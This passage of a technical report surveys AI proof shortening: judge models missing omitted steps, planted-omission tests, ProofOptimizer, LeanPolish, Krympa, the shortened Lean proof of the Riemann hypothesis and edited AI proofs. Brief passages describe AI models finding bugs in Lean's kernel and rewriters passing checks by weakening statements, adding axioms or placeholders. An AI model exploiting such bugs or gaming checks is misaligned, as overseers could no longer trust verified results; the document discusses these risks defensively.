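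Under the shortening prompt, the model must keep all critical steps, add nothing new and leave out no computation critical to the solution. A judge model then receives the problem, the original and the rewrite, and must decide whether all critical steps are still present, whether the meaning is unchanged with nothing new introduced, whether the two texts are equally correct and complete, and whether any critical computation is missing. These criteria cover both omissions and additions, but the judge gives a single yes or no for the whole text. The prompt doesn't require it to list the steps or show where each one went.

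The judge accepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites as fully valid, and 88.1% of those by Grok-4.1-Fast, which cut more. The remaining rewrites may omit something, add something or change the meaning. The difference between the two models is consistent with a trade-off between brevity and completeness, although two models are too few to establish one. The faults mattered little for the paper's own purpose of rating models' conciseness, since excluding the invalid rewrites moved no model's rating by more than 10 to 15 points, and the ratings differ by up to 1,800 points between models.

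Petrov and colleagues do not report how often people agree with these verdicts. Their human study covers other judgements. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the annotators 85.3% of the time about which of two proofs was conceptually simpler, and 82.1% of the time about which needed less computation. A model that makes such comparisons well can still overlook a missing condition.

They did check a related test by hand. Before comparing the style of two proofs, they use GPT-OSS-120B to check that both have the correct answer and a complete argument. The completeness prompt uses nearly the same rules that Dekoninck and colleagues gave their human judges. On 200 solutions, this filter agreed 183 times with the judgement of the full proof by GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The researchers examined the 17 disagreements and decided that the filter was right in 4 and wrong in 13. In 10 of those 13 errors, it had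 accepted a solution with an important step missing, which is the kind of error that matters for rewrites.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from telling models to write briefly from the start. The table shows how two such instructions changed the percentage of problems with a correct and complete solution for four of the eleven models.

| Model | Normal prompt | Change with mild prompt | Change with strong prompt |
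|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.4% | −5.5 points | −31.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | −0.1 | −9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | −7.9 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | +3.9 | +5.0 |

The median change over all eleven was −5.5 points with the mild prompt and −10.9 with the strong one. Petrov and colleagues attribute the losses to models skipping critical steps or asserting them without proof. However, only the mild prompt also forbids skipping computation steps and requires a self-contained proof, so some of the additional loss with the strong prompt may come from dropping those instructions rather than from the stronger request for brevity. That would be a reason to keep them in any shortening prompt.

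### How judge models handle a missing step

Madiraju directly tested whether judges notice a planted gap. Four small models judged whether the answer followed in solutions to school word problems. The solutions came in three versions: intact, with a required calculation deleted, and with an invented fact added. The table shows how often each model called a solution invalid.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
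|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Many of those verdicts may have been reasonable, because the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a missing calculation in a word problem is often easy to infer. Madiraju therefore treats the figures as a measure of insensitivity to omissions rather than of accepting bad reasoning. The largest judge flagged invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps, so it was able to reject a solution. All four judges are far weaker than the best current models, which may do much better.

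The same weakness appears in longer proofs by stronger models, even when no one has planted errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people annotated the individual steps of solutions to Olympiad-level problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case in a proof by cases. The annotators caught both errors, but a 36-billion-parameter judge model accepted both steps.

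*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, when given a proof with an incomplete case analysis, invented the missing justification and then accepted the proof as if it had included that justification. All six models tested showed this behavior. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

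One of their remedies, the "Proof Repair" prompt, makes use of this habit by telling the judge to try to repair the proof and to mark it incorrect if it needs any specific change, such as adding a missing case or an extra hypothesis. This would work well for rewrites because one can look up each repair in the original. If the repair is there, the rewriter deleted it. Otherwise, either the original has the same gap or the judge has found a different way to fill it.

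Strict checking can reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues found that some prompts that were good at catching errors rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and their strictest prompt still identified only 108 of 140 known errors. A strict step-by-step grading prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, possibly because the model flagged a local problem that another part of the proof resolved. Similarly, a checker comparing a rewrite with its original can wrongly flag a step as missing if it looks for the step only where the original had it.

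Dividing a check among specialized prompts or judges helps. Naik and colleagues combined five runs of a general prompt with seven runs of specialized prompts, such as one that checks how the proof uses theorems, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve runs did. This raised smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step, which matched human labels better than a single general judge. Checks of rewrites can naturally be divided by kind of omission, with one run looking only for missing conditions, another for missing cases, and so on.

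### Measuring a checker with planted omissions

The most direct way to measure how many omissions a checker misses is to plant some. The tester takes rewrites that a person has confirmed to be complete, deletes a necessary step from some of them, and smooths the text. The checker then reviews the altered and untouched rewrites, mixed together, without knowing which are which. The test measures the share of planted omissions that the checker catches and the share of untouched rewrites that it wrongly flags.

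The share of defective rewrites a checker catches and the share of sound ones it wrongly flags both matter. If 50 of 1,000 rewrites are defective, a checker that catches 60% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will catch 30 defective rewrites, miss 20, and flag 95 sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
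| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 rewrites that pass, 20 are defective, so the check has cut the defect rate from 5% to 2.3%. A reviewer who reads the 125 flagged rewrites will find a real omission in about one in four.

With d for the share of rewrites that are defective, s for the share of defects caught and f for the share of sound rewrites wrongly flagged, the defect rate among those that pass is

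d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The result depends heavily on d. If the same checker checked a collection where 20% of the rewrites were defective, 10% of those that passed would still be defective. With Gemma-4-26B's rates on Madiraju's test (4.7% of defective rewrites caught and 2.0% of sound ones wrongly flagged), checking would lower a defect rate of 5% only to 4.9%. Knowing that a rewrite passed is therefore of little use without d and the checker's two rates.

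A checker can also get a perfect score on a small test and still miss some omissions. If it misses a share m of all omissions, the probability that it catches 100 in a row is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% for m = 3%. So catching all 100 planted omissions only rules out miss rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the highest miss rate still possible is 3 divided by the number of planted omissions, so showing that a checker misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 planted omissions with no misses. The test must also include sound rewrites, because a checker that flags every rewrite catches every omission.

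All of this assumes that each planted omission is a real defect. That is hard to guarantee in prose because the missing fact may still appear elsewhere, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for planting errors in research papers. One kind of error is a missing case, such as an argument that considers only x > 0 but concludes that the result holds for every x. A program finds places for the errors, Gemini 3 Flash writes the changes, and further checks reject edits that change nothing, overlap or leave garbled formulas. A verifier then judges each remaining edit separately. For formal proofs, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) uses Lean, which must accept the correct version and reject the faulty one. Lean can't check whether a step missing from a prose proof matters to its intended reader, so a person still has to confirm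 the defects in prose.

Sound rewrites need the same care. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests checkers on research papers in which the only labelled errors are those their authors later disclosed. Anything else a checker flags counts as a false alarm, even though it may be an undisclosed error, so the measured false-alarm rate is only an upper limit. Similarly, if someone wrongly labels a rewrite complete, a checker that correctly flags the omission is counted as raising a false alarm.

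*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) changed a single line in each of a set of real proofs, for example by turning "=" into "≠" or "closed interval" into "open interval". Models became much worse at finding the change as the proofs got longer, although the data were noisy. This is a reason to plant omissions in texts as long as the real ones. But a checker that finds altered lines may still miss deleted ones, just as Gemma-4-26B found invented facts but missed deleted steps. A checker can also be good at noticing missing calculations and poor at noticing missing conditions, so each kind of omission needs enough examples to be measured separately. A hundred omissions planted in ten proofs provide less information than a hundred each planted in a different proof, because a checker that follows a proof well will probably find most of the gaps in it.

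### When the same model rewrites and judges

Many planted omissions are unlike the ones a rewriter makes. A model that shortens a proof removes the steps it classes as unimportant. If it then checks its own rewrite, it will probably class those steps the same way and report that nothing critical is missing. Both of Petrov and colleagues' prompts leave the model to decide what "critical" means. A model could therefore be good at detecting omissions that somebody else planted but still miss its own.

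None of the studies above measures this effect for rewrites, but some of their results suggest that it is real. Petrov and colleagues cite the Open Proof Corpus as evidence that models may be worse at judging their own solutions than at judging others'. They also tried several smaller or cheaper models as judges of full proofs and found them either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favor of certain models. They don't name the LLM that judged the shortened proofs. If it was GPT-OSS-120B, which does most of the judging in the paper, part of that model's lead over Grok-4.1-Fast (94.1% against 88.1%) could come from judging its own work.

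Using a different model as the judge should help, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Naik and colleagues developed their set of prompts on GPT-OSS-120B and found that it also improved the other open models. They conclude that the models share many weaknesses. Suppose each of two judges misses 40% of omissions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same omission 16% of the time, so they miss 8 of 50 defective rewrites. If they miss exactly the same omissions, they miss 20, the same number as one judge alone.

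Two judges can agree because both missed the same gap. When Petrov and colleagues compared their filter with GPT-5.4, they examined only the 17 solutions on which the two disagreed. The resulting accuracy of 93.5% counts all 183 agreements as correct, so the true accuracy on this sample could be lower if both models missed a gap in any of them. A person could estimate how much lower by reading a random selection of the agreements.

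To measure errors shared between rewriting and checking, two models could each shorten the same 200 proofs. People who have not seen any verdicts would compare each rewrite with its original to find the omissions, and both models would then judge all 400 rewrites. If the first model misses 50% of its own omissions and the second misses only 30% of them, the second may be the better judge. But if the first model also catches more of the second's omissions than the second does, each model probably overlooks what it cut.

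## Shortening proofs that a computer checks

If a rewrite drops a necessary inference from a Lean proof, the proof fails when Lean checks it. Suppose the problem about n+1 is to prove that, for every natural number n greater than 0, n+1 divides n²+1 if and only if n = 1. The proof has to cover both directions of the "if and only if", so if the rewrite omits the check that n = 1 works, Lean reports an unproved goal. The proof also fails if it never uses the condition n > 0, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, which also satisfies the divisibility condition (1 divides 1).

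A rewrite that passes the computer's check proves the same theorem as the original, even if it uses a completely different argument. Nobody has to compare the two texts to confirm this.

### What else has to hold

A rewriter can also make a proof shorter by proving less. Adding the assumption n < 10 to the problem above leaves only nine cases, which Lean can test one by one. The check is only informative if several other conditions hold:

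| Condition | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The statement is unchanged | The rewriter adds an assumption such as n < 10. |
| The definitions behind it are unchanged | The statement reads the same but means something else. |
| There are no placeholders | The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean gives only a warning. |
| There are no new axioms | The rewriter assumes the theorem, or something that implies it. |

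Programs can check all four. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list includes any `sorry`. Most of mathlib relies on three standard axioms: `propext` (two statements that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any non-empty type) and `Quot.sound` (if one groups objects by a relation, related objects count as equal).

The kernel itself could also contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and describes a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run several independently written checkers on it, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

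The kernel checks a much more detailed proof than the one a person reads. A Lean proof usually consists of *tactics*, commands that construct parts of the proof automatically. To show that x² − 5y² is never 2, one can switch to remainders modulo 5 and write `decide`, which makes Lean test all 25 pairs of remainders. The kernel checks every case, though the reader sees only the word `decide`. A prose proof could silently omit the 5, but a Lean proof has to include it because it determines which remainders to test. Lean will still accept the proof if it never mentions that y makes no difference.

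### ProofOptimizer

Because Lean rejects broken proofs automatically, a model can learn to shorten proofs by trial and error. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, without examples of proofs that people had shortened. They wanted to shorten proofs written by models that were rewarded only for correctness during training. One of these models, Seed-Prover, wrote a 4,357-line Lean proof for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

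Gu and colleagues measure length in Lean tokens, which are roughly the separate words and symbols of the code. A long name counts no more than a short one, and comments are not counted.

To create proofs for practice, a model turned written solutions into Lean outlines, usually of two to ten steps, and each step became a separate theorem. This gave 518,000 theorems, of which 307,000 remained after trivial ones were removed. An existing model, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 145,000 of the remaining theorems.

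Training began with *expert iteration*, in which a model learns from its own best attempts:

1. The model writes four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean checks them, and the system keeps the shortest valid proof, or the original if no valid version is shorter.
3. If the new proof is at most 80% as long as the old one, the pair becomes a training example. This threshold discourages trivial cuts.
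4. The model trains on these examples, and the next round starts from the shortened proofs.

Three rounds produced one version of the model. For another, Gu and colleagues stopped after two rounds and switched to reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight candidates for each proof. If |x| is the length of the original and |y| that of the candidate, the reward is

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x| if the candidate is valid and no longer than the original, and 0 otherwise

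The paper describes the reward as the relative reduction in length, so cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 60 earns 0.4. (The printed formula reverses the subtraction in the numerator, which would penalize shortening.) An empty proof earns nothing, whereas a reward based on the probability of the answer would favor it.

The trained model is one part of a longer procedure. A *linter*, a program that looks for flaws in code, first removes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes several candidate proofs, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the input for the next round.

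Two metrics describe the result of k attempts on a proof p. A valid candidate that is shorter than p counts at its own length, and every other candidate counts as |p|. The smallest of these k numbers is *min@k*, and the corresponding relative reduction is

red@k = 1 − min@k / |p|

Suppose a proof has 400 tokens and the model offers four candidates: a valid one of 300, an invalid one of 120, a valid one of 250 and a valid one of 500. They count as 300, 400, 250 and 400, so min@4 is 250 and red@4 is 37.5%. The 120-token candidate has no effect on the score because it is invalid.

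The table shows average reductions in percent, measured from the proofs that the linter had already cleaned. miniF2F is a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and PutnamBench comes from an American undergraduate competition. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote the original proofs.

| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
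| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| 7B model before this training | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| After expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved typical attempts but made them more alike, so the best of 32 attempts was slightly worse than after expert iteration. Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for repeated shortening. Six rounds of 64 candidates and two rounds of 1,024 shortened proofs by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench.

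These averages give every proof the same weight, and long proofs were harder to shorten. The mean length fell from 334 to 75 tokens on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, so the total length fell by only 78% and 45%. Seed-Prover's proofs of four IMO 2025 problems shrank by 43.8% to 53.8%, with an average of 49% according to the paper. The first problem's proof still had 20,506 tokens after shortening.

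In one experiment with the expert-iteration model, Lean rejected 37% of 12,416 candidate rewrites of miniF2F proofs and 73% of 4,800 for PutnamBench. Some probably failed on details of Lean's syntax rather than on a missing inference. Still, the rates suggest how many faulty rewrites of long proofs a person or judge model might have to catch if the proofs were in prose.

Goedel-Prover-V2 then tried to repair the failed candidates using Lean's error messages. It repaired 62% of them on miniF2F and 17% on PutnamBench, but most repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after another pass of the linter, only 4.8% and 1.8% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best candidate that had needed no repair, so generating new candidates was more effective.

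### Checking time and training

Shorter proofs are usually quicker to check. After repeated shortening, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs ran more than 10% faster and 22 ran more than 50% faster. On miniF2F, the figures were 114 and 56 out of 194. However, some proofs became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every value in a range.

Gu and colleagues then minimized *heartbeats*, Lean's measure of computing effort, instead of length. The number of miniF2F proofs that ran more than 10% faster rose to 138, and none needed noticeably more heartbeats. The proofs were slightly longer than before but far shorter than the originals. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a later system that jointly optimizes length, heartbeats, and whether a proof works in several versions of Lean.

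Shortened proofs also made somewhat better training data. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on original proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems, averaging 85. The second model scored about 2% higher on miniF2F, a result they call preliminary. This contrasts with the experiments on prose solutions, where training on rewrites often reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that a Lean proof with a missing inference never enters the training set.

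### ImProver and LeanPolish

*ImProver* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) needs no training. It prompts GPT-4o to rewrite a proof, giving it relevant library material and a description of what remains to be proved at each point. Gu and colleagues report that it can shorten proofs written by people but works poorly on the very long ones that models write. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro similar descriptions of the intermediate goals. This raised the average reduction in proof length from a single attempt only slightly, from 24.3% to 26.4% on miniF2F and from 5.5% to 6.1% on PutnamBench.

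A later program, LeanPolish, makes small edits by fixed rules. As Bourigault (2026), in *LEANPOLISH*, explains, it works in four phases:

1. Wherever a tactic finishes a goal, it tries up to 15 standard tactics in a fixed order and proposes the first shorter one that works.
2. It merges near-duplicate facts within a proof into one more general fact.
3. It deletes facts that the proof never uses.
4. It removes commands that never run or that do nothing.

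Lean checks the result after the edits. The program changes the proofs but never the statements, so it meets the first condition in the table above.

A filter also prevents some valid edits. If a step names a particular lemma or divides the proof into cases, the program does not replace that step with a general-purpose tactic unless it is a block of several commands. Bourigault describes the filter as a preference for maintainable proofs, since correctness does not require it. The filter also modestly protects the original argument by keeping the parts that help a reader see why a step holds.

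A single pass of the program removed 19.7% of the tokens from a set of miniF2F proofs and 6.1% from 19 PutnamBench proofs. Running it on its own output until nothing changed raised these figures to 27.5% and 16.1%, because one edit often makes another possible. On a sample of mathlib, which people wrote and reviewed, a single pass removed only 0.27%. These figures are not directly comparable with ProofOptimizer's, since the proofs and the method of averaging differ. The simplest step, running a linter, shortened Gu and colleagues' miniF2F proofs from an average of 334 tokens to 302, but in Bourigault's study mathlib's linter for useless tactics saved at most 0.01%.

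Bourigault also trained language models on the edits. On the 19 PutnamBench proofs, a model that rewrites whole proofs cut 2.8% of the tokens before this training and 5.5% afterwards. However, Bourigault warns that a model can learn the wrong thing from verified edits. One model learned to pick the successful tactic from those that LeanPolish had tried, and got every case right. A rule that ignored the mathematics and picked whichever of those tactics came last in the fixed order also got every case right, because LeanPolish had stopped at its first success. After Bourigault recorded the results for all 15 tactics, the trained model chose the best one 70.1% of the time.

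### Krympa: shortening without a language model

Search programs that use no neural network can make even larger cuts in some proofs. The example comes from Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project, which studies how equations about a single operation ◇ imply one another. One of its results is that if

x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))

holds for all x, y and z, then so does

x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z))).

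Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, found a proof with 62 steps that nobody could make sense of, and Tao invited people to find another proof by any means. Twee, a prover that specializes in equations, found one with 137 steps. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) presents *Krympa*, a tool that combines the two provers and reduces the proof to 20 steps, 13 from Twee and 7 from Vampire.

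Vampire's proofs start by assuming that the conclusion is false and derive a contradiction. Krympa turns this into a direct proof and treats each intermediate result as a lemma. It then gives both provers three versions of the task for each lemma:

- Prove it from the original equation alone, which may lead to a completely new argument.
- Prove it with the help of the earlier lemmas, which tends to give a variant of the old argument.
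- Prove a more general version, with part of the formula replaced by a variable. This version may be false, but if it is true, its proof can be shorter.

The tool keeps the shortest proof of each lemma. To assemble a proof of the theorem, it picks one lemma to start from and a later one to reach, looks for the shortest route through both, and repeats this with other pairs. A route may skip the later lemma. Kondylidou and colleagues also ran the tool on 1,431 implications from the same project, and one proof shrank from 151 steps to 10.

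The explanation of the method includes a schematic proof that reaches its conclusion in seven steps, using six lemmas. The shortened version takes five steps. It keeps the first and third lemmas, replaces the second with a new one and drops the other three. Counting the conclusion, three of the seven original statements remain, so step coverage is only 43%, although nothing is missing from the new proof.

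### The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a much shorter version that he had made with colleagues and Claude. The repository, lsernau's *grh-lean*, is described as a short proof of the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which also covers a wider family of functions called the Dirichlet L-functions.

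It contains two editions. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gives details from the repository's README file:

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 million | about 300,000 | about 76,000 |
| Lines including comments and blanks | – | 477,000 | 113,000 |
| Files | about 175,000 | 801 | 792 |

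The original had comments in only one file and took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The new version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if mathlib is already compiled. According to the README, Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, and the people involved mainly gave directions and suggestions.

Other people had already tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8% and that the trimmed version never compiled. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original, shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other, which helps explain why so little could be removed. No file is obviously superfluous, although individual results inside a file may be. Deleting unused code also leaves duplicates in place, because if two files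 prove the same lemma under different names and later files use both, neither copy is unused. Nor does it shorten an unnecessarily long route to a result, since the proof uses the steps along that route.

Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but Jay quotes his outline. Sernau unfolded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then folded the result back into definitions. This allowed him to simplify across files. Suppose one file defines s(n) = n², another defines d(n) = s(n+1) − s(n), and a third uses several lemmas about s and d to prove that d(n) − 2n = 1. No single file looks wasteful, but with the definitions unfolded, the claim becomes (n+1)² − n² − 2n = 1, which takes one line of algebra to prove. The rewriter can then restate it in terms of d and delete the lemmas if nothing else uses them.

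The rewrite proves the same theorem as the original, but some parts needed completely different arguments. Sernau's example is that the new version removes all the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in number theory.

Checking the statement was comparatively easy because mathlib already contained it. Sutherland (2026) quotes the definition in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation, it is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The Riemann zeta function, ζ, has no finite value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point.

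Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the original proof the day after its release, confirming that the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. To check that the code proves the right statement, the community wrote a separate "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof and imports only mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. To check that the proof is valid, the community ran several checkers on an exported copy, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them. Two of these checkers, including Breitner's *con-leche*, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

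Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated this kind of check on the compact edition. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five theorems have the same statements as in the original and depend only on the three standard axioms. Every file compiled and passed a recheck by Lean's kernel. A program called Comparator matched the statements against the challenge file and spent five hours running six kernels on the proof, and all six accepted it. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the isolated environment in which Comparator normally runs, but Andrew Sutherland's runs in that environment gave the same result.

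The new proof's certainty does not depend on the old proof being correct, so nobody had to compare the new proof's 76,000 lines with the old one's 17 million.

### What the kernel does not protect

A proof can pass every check without anyone understanding it. Jay notes that the people who made the short version said no mathematician had yet read it in full and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation of the original argument for the zeta function, with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions "stated in classical terms", without proving any of them outright. The theorem is not in doubt, because Lean has checked the whole proof, but a reader who wants to follow the argument from the draft still has thirteen gaps to fill.

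Shortening can make that work easier or harder. Using a ratio of lines to pages calculated for the original, Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The ratio may well not hold, because code written to be as short as possible is likely to be denser. The readable edition is about four times as long, but it includes a guide to the proof and much more documentation. The kernel and Gu and colleagues' measure of length both ignore comments, so when the only aim is a low token count, there is no reason to write or keep them.

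The formal statement may also differ from the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

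A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous than a false one. If somebody added to Fermat's Last Theorem the conditions that the numbers are positive and a = b, the result would be correct and easy to prove, since 2aⁿ = cⁿ would make the n-th root of 2 a fraction. The kernel would accept that proof and any valid shorter version of it. A similar problem occurs with prose proofs released with Lean files. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI papers, the Lean code does not state the main theorem.

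Letting a rewriter change definitions is particularly risky. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis depends only on mathlib, which the shortened version did not alter. By contrast, the AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports that the file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. A rewriter who unfolded and refolded definitions in such a library could change the theorem without changing the line that states it. Comparing the statement with a challenge file would catch this only if that file had its own copy of the definitions and someone had checked them. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26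 exceptional cases in the classification.

### Lemmas that other proofs can use

Shortening one proof can also remove results that later proofs would have needed. Suppose proving a lemma takes c tokens, stating it takes s, and citing it takes r. If k proofs need the lemma, the total cost is

- s + c + k·r tokens if it has a statement of its own
- k·c tokens if each proof contains the whole argument

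With c = 100, s = 20 and r = 5, a single use takes 125 tokens with the lemma and 100 without it. Ten uses take 170 tokens with the lemma and 1,000 without it. A program that shortens proofs one at a time counts only the uses within the current proof, so it can shorten that proof by inlining a lemma that ten other proofs could share. LeanPolish merges similar facts only within a proof, and only when this saves space there. Such mergers made up just 0.8% of its edits.

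AI-written proofs make poor use of intermediate results. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's Lean proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than they would be without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. However, a claim that doesn't save space may still show a reader where the argument is going, so deleting all such claims would not necessarily improve the proofs. Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more automation. Leaving automation aside, they are no more compressible than mathlib's.

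A study from late 2026 examines what this means for later work. It defines the *compression debt* of a theorem as the extent to which its proof is written out in full instead of being divided into named lemmas that others can cite. The study covers the 156,127 theorems of mathlib and compares 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 projects led by people. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study's abstract, reports these findings:

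- People and agents alike are less likely to build on a theorem with a high compression debt.
- Among theorems of the same length, agents build on ones with the same debt as people do.
- The agents' own proofs have a far higher debt and are about twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length.

The second finding suggests that the problem is in what the agents write, which is harder to build on, rather than in which theorems they choose to build on. The factor of twenty is weaker evidence of waste, because statements of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and a new research result may need a lot of groundwork that mathlib does not contain.

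Barlark also reports that review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years, which would not close a gap of this size. Deliberate rewriting can be much faster. It shortened the Riemann hypothesis proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days. But a lower line count does not mean the lemmas in the new version are easier to reuse.

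## Edited proofs and reasoning in published AI mathematics

AI companies also publish proofs in prose, usually after people have edited the model's text. No kernel checks these edits, so readers must compare them with the original or trust someone who has. The best-documented case is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. Besides the model's own answer, there are three rewrites: an edited proof, a shortened chain of thought, and a new version of the proof by nine outside mathematicians.

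### How the proof works

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that, for some constant C, this number is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) once n is large, where the exponent tends to 1 as n grows. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which n points can have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

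Erdős's own construction is a square grid, whose points one can treat as the Gaussian integers a + bi. There, a prime such as 5 splits into two conjugate factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor from each of many such primes produces many grid vectors of the same length. The new proof keeps a fixed set of t primes and enlarges the number system instead. In outline:

1. Build a *tower*, an infinite sequence of number systems that each contain the one before. In a system of size f, each of the t primes splits into f pairs of conjugate factors.
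2. Choose one factor from each pair, which is possible in 2^(tf) ways. The factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not be numbers, so many choices are lost. At least e^(γf) complex numbers of absolute value 1 remain, where γ > 0 is the same for the whole tower.
3. Treat the number system as a lattice with f complex coordinates. Shift it suitably and keep the points whose coordinates all lie in a disc of radius R. If R is large enough, an average of at least e^(γf/2) of the numbers from step 2 lead from a kept point to another kept point.
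4. Plot only the first coordinate. This gives n points in the plane with at least ½·n·e^(γf/2) pairs at distance 1. Since n is at most e^(Bf) for a constant B, the number of pairs is at least n^(1+δ) for large f, with δ = γ/(4B).

### From the model's response to the edited proof

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* describes how its text was produced. The model answered an AI-written prompt, and people at OpenAI studied the answer only after an AI grading pipeline had rated it very likely correct. After some AI-assisted checking and rewriting, they sent a draft to outside mathematicians, who confirmed that the proof was correct. Alon and colleagues describe the file they worked from as the model's proof "expositionally refined through human interactions with Codex", OpenAI's coding agent.

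The published file also contains the model's final response word for word, so anyone can compare the two. The response takes up about three pages and the whole file 18, so the editors mostly added material. But they also left some things out:

| In the model's response | In the edited proof |
|---|---|
| The reason for using a tower based on the number 3 | The same tower, without that reason |
| A formula for counting ideals, which limits how many choices step 2 loses | The method in words, with references to textbooks |
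| The remark that C/log log n eventually falls below δ | Nothing |
| "A packing argument" for n ≤ e^(Bf) | The full calculation, with an explicit B |
| Theorems by name, but no papers | 30 references |

None of the cuts breaks the argument. Readers can find the missing count of ideals through the references. The omitted remark about C/log log n connects the theorem to Erdős's conjecture, and any mathematician can restore it in a line.

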